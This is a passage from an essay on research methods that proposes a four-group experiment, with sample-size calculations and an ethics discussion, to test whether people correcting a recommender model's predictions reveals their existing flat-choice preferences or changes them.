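People who disagree about whether a change was legitimate can still agree on what evidence would count against their view. If people accept false predictions as readily as true ones, that would count against the view that they are discovering their preferences or reflecting on them, while accepting false predictions less readily would count against the critics' view.

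Suppose 75% of people choose the flat their model favours when they see no prediction, and 85% do when they see a true prediction. If a prediction of the opposite choice lowers the figure from 75% to 65%, each prediction shifts choices 10 points towards the flat it names, and it hardly matters whether the prediction is true. If the opposite prediction lowers the figure only to 74%, people are recognising something in the true prediction that the false one lacks.

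Researchers can also tell people how the prediction was produced. Someone who learns that it came from a stranger's model has a reason to reconsider if she changed her answer because she trusted the computer, but she should keep her new answer if she changed it for a good reason. This makes reflective endorsement a harder test, since she endorses her answer knowing what influenced it.

Waiting a few weeks will remove the effects of a passing suggestion, but a preference that lasts isn't necessarily the person's own. Wu cites studies in which swapping photographs affected people's later choices between faces, and secretly reversing their answers to political questions shifted how they intended to vote. Researchers therefore also need choices the person made before seeing the display. If a correction reveals an existing preference, the corrected model should predict those earlier choices better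 too, as the MovieLens guesses matched ratings from years before.

### An experiment with four groups

One experiment could combine these tests by extending the conjoint study described earlier. It would add a group that gets no feedback and measure whether the people, as well as the models, have changed.

In the first session, everyone makes 40 choices between flats without seeing any predictions. The researchers fit a model to 30 of each person's choices and hold out the other ten. They then randomly assign each person to one of four groups for the next 15 minutes.

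| Group | What people do | What comparing it with true feedback shows |
|---|---|---|
| True feedback | See and correct their own model's predictions | |
| Sham feedback | See and correct predictions from someone else's model | Whether it matters that the predictions are their own |
| Extra questions | Make more choices without predictions | Whether feedback is a better use of the time |
| No feedback | Do an unrelated task | Whether feedback helps at all |

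In the first two groups, people choose between the flats before the prediction appears. They can then explain why the prediction is wrong or change their answer, and the researchers record their answers from before and after they see it. The sham predictions should come from a model about as confident as the person's own model. Otherwise people may reject them for seeming too uncertain or too extreme.

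Two weeks later, everyone makes 20 new choices without seeing predictions. Some of these flats should have features that the first session left out, such as a nursery nearby. The main measure is how many of these choices each person's updated model predicts correctly.

The researchers should also test the original models, from before the feedback, on the same later choices. Suppose the original models predict 70% of choices in the group with no feedback and 74% in the group with true feedback. The original models have not changed, so the difference must come from the people. They may have become more consistent, or they may have moved towards the predictions they saw. If people in the sham group have moved towards a stranger's model, it becomes more likely that the true-feedback group also moved towards the predictions. If the updated models predict 78% in the true-feedback group, the additional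 four points come from improvement in the models.

If the updated models better predict both later choices and the ten choices held out from the first session, the corrections probably revealed preferences that people already had. If the models improve only on later choices, people's preferences have probably changed, and the sham group can help show whether seeing any prediction would have had the same effect.

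The number of people needed depends on the size of the gain and how much accuracy varies between people. For a comparison of two groups,

n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / gain)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the gain if it is real. If the feedback raises accuracy by 4 percentage points and the standard deviation is 12 points, each group needs 2 × 7.85 × 9, or about 141 people. Four groups need 564. If a fifth of recruits don't come back for the second session, the researchers should recruit about 705.

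A gain of 4 points may be optimistic, since only one of the gains that Wojtowicz and colleagues found was that large. Detecting a gain of 2 points would take about 565 people per group. Comparing true feedback with each of the other three groups also takes three tests, which makes it more likely that at least one result is significant by chance. Dividing the 5% significance level by three to allow for this raises the number of people needed to detect a 4-point gain from 141 to about 188 per group.

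Longer tests could reduce the number of people needed. If the models are about 75% accurate, luck alone gives a person's score on 20 choices a standard deviation of 9.7 points, compared with a total of 12. With 40 choices, the total standard deviation would fall to about 9.9 and the study would need about 95 people per group, provided that people don't get tired and careless.

The sham group raises an ethical problem, because the researchers would be misleading people about their own preferences. Warning everyone that some predictions may be false would be more honest, but it could weaken the effect, since people respond less to a system they think is unreliable. Wu handled a similar deception by explaining it to participants afterwards and letting them withdraw their data. Here, the researchers could use the debriefing as the final test. They would tell each person whose model she had seen,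 show her any answers she had changed, and ask which changes she still wanted to keep.
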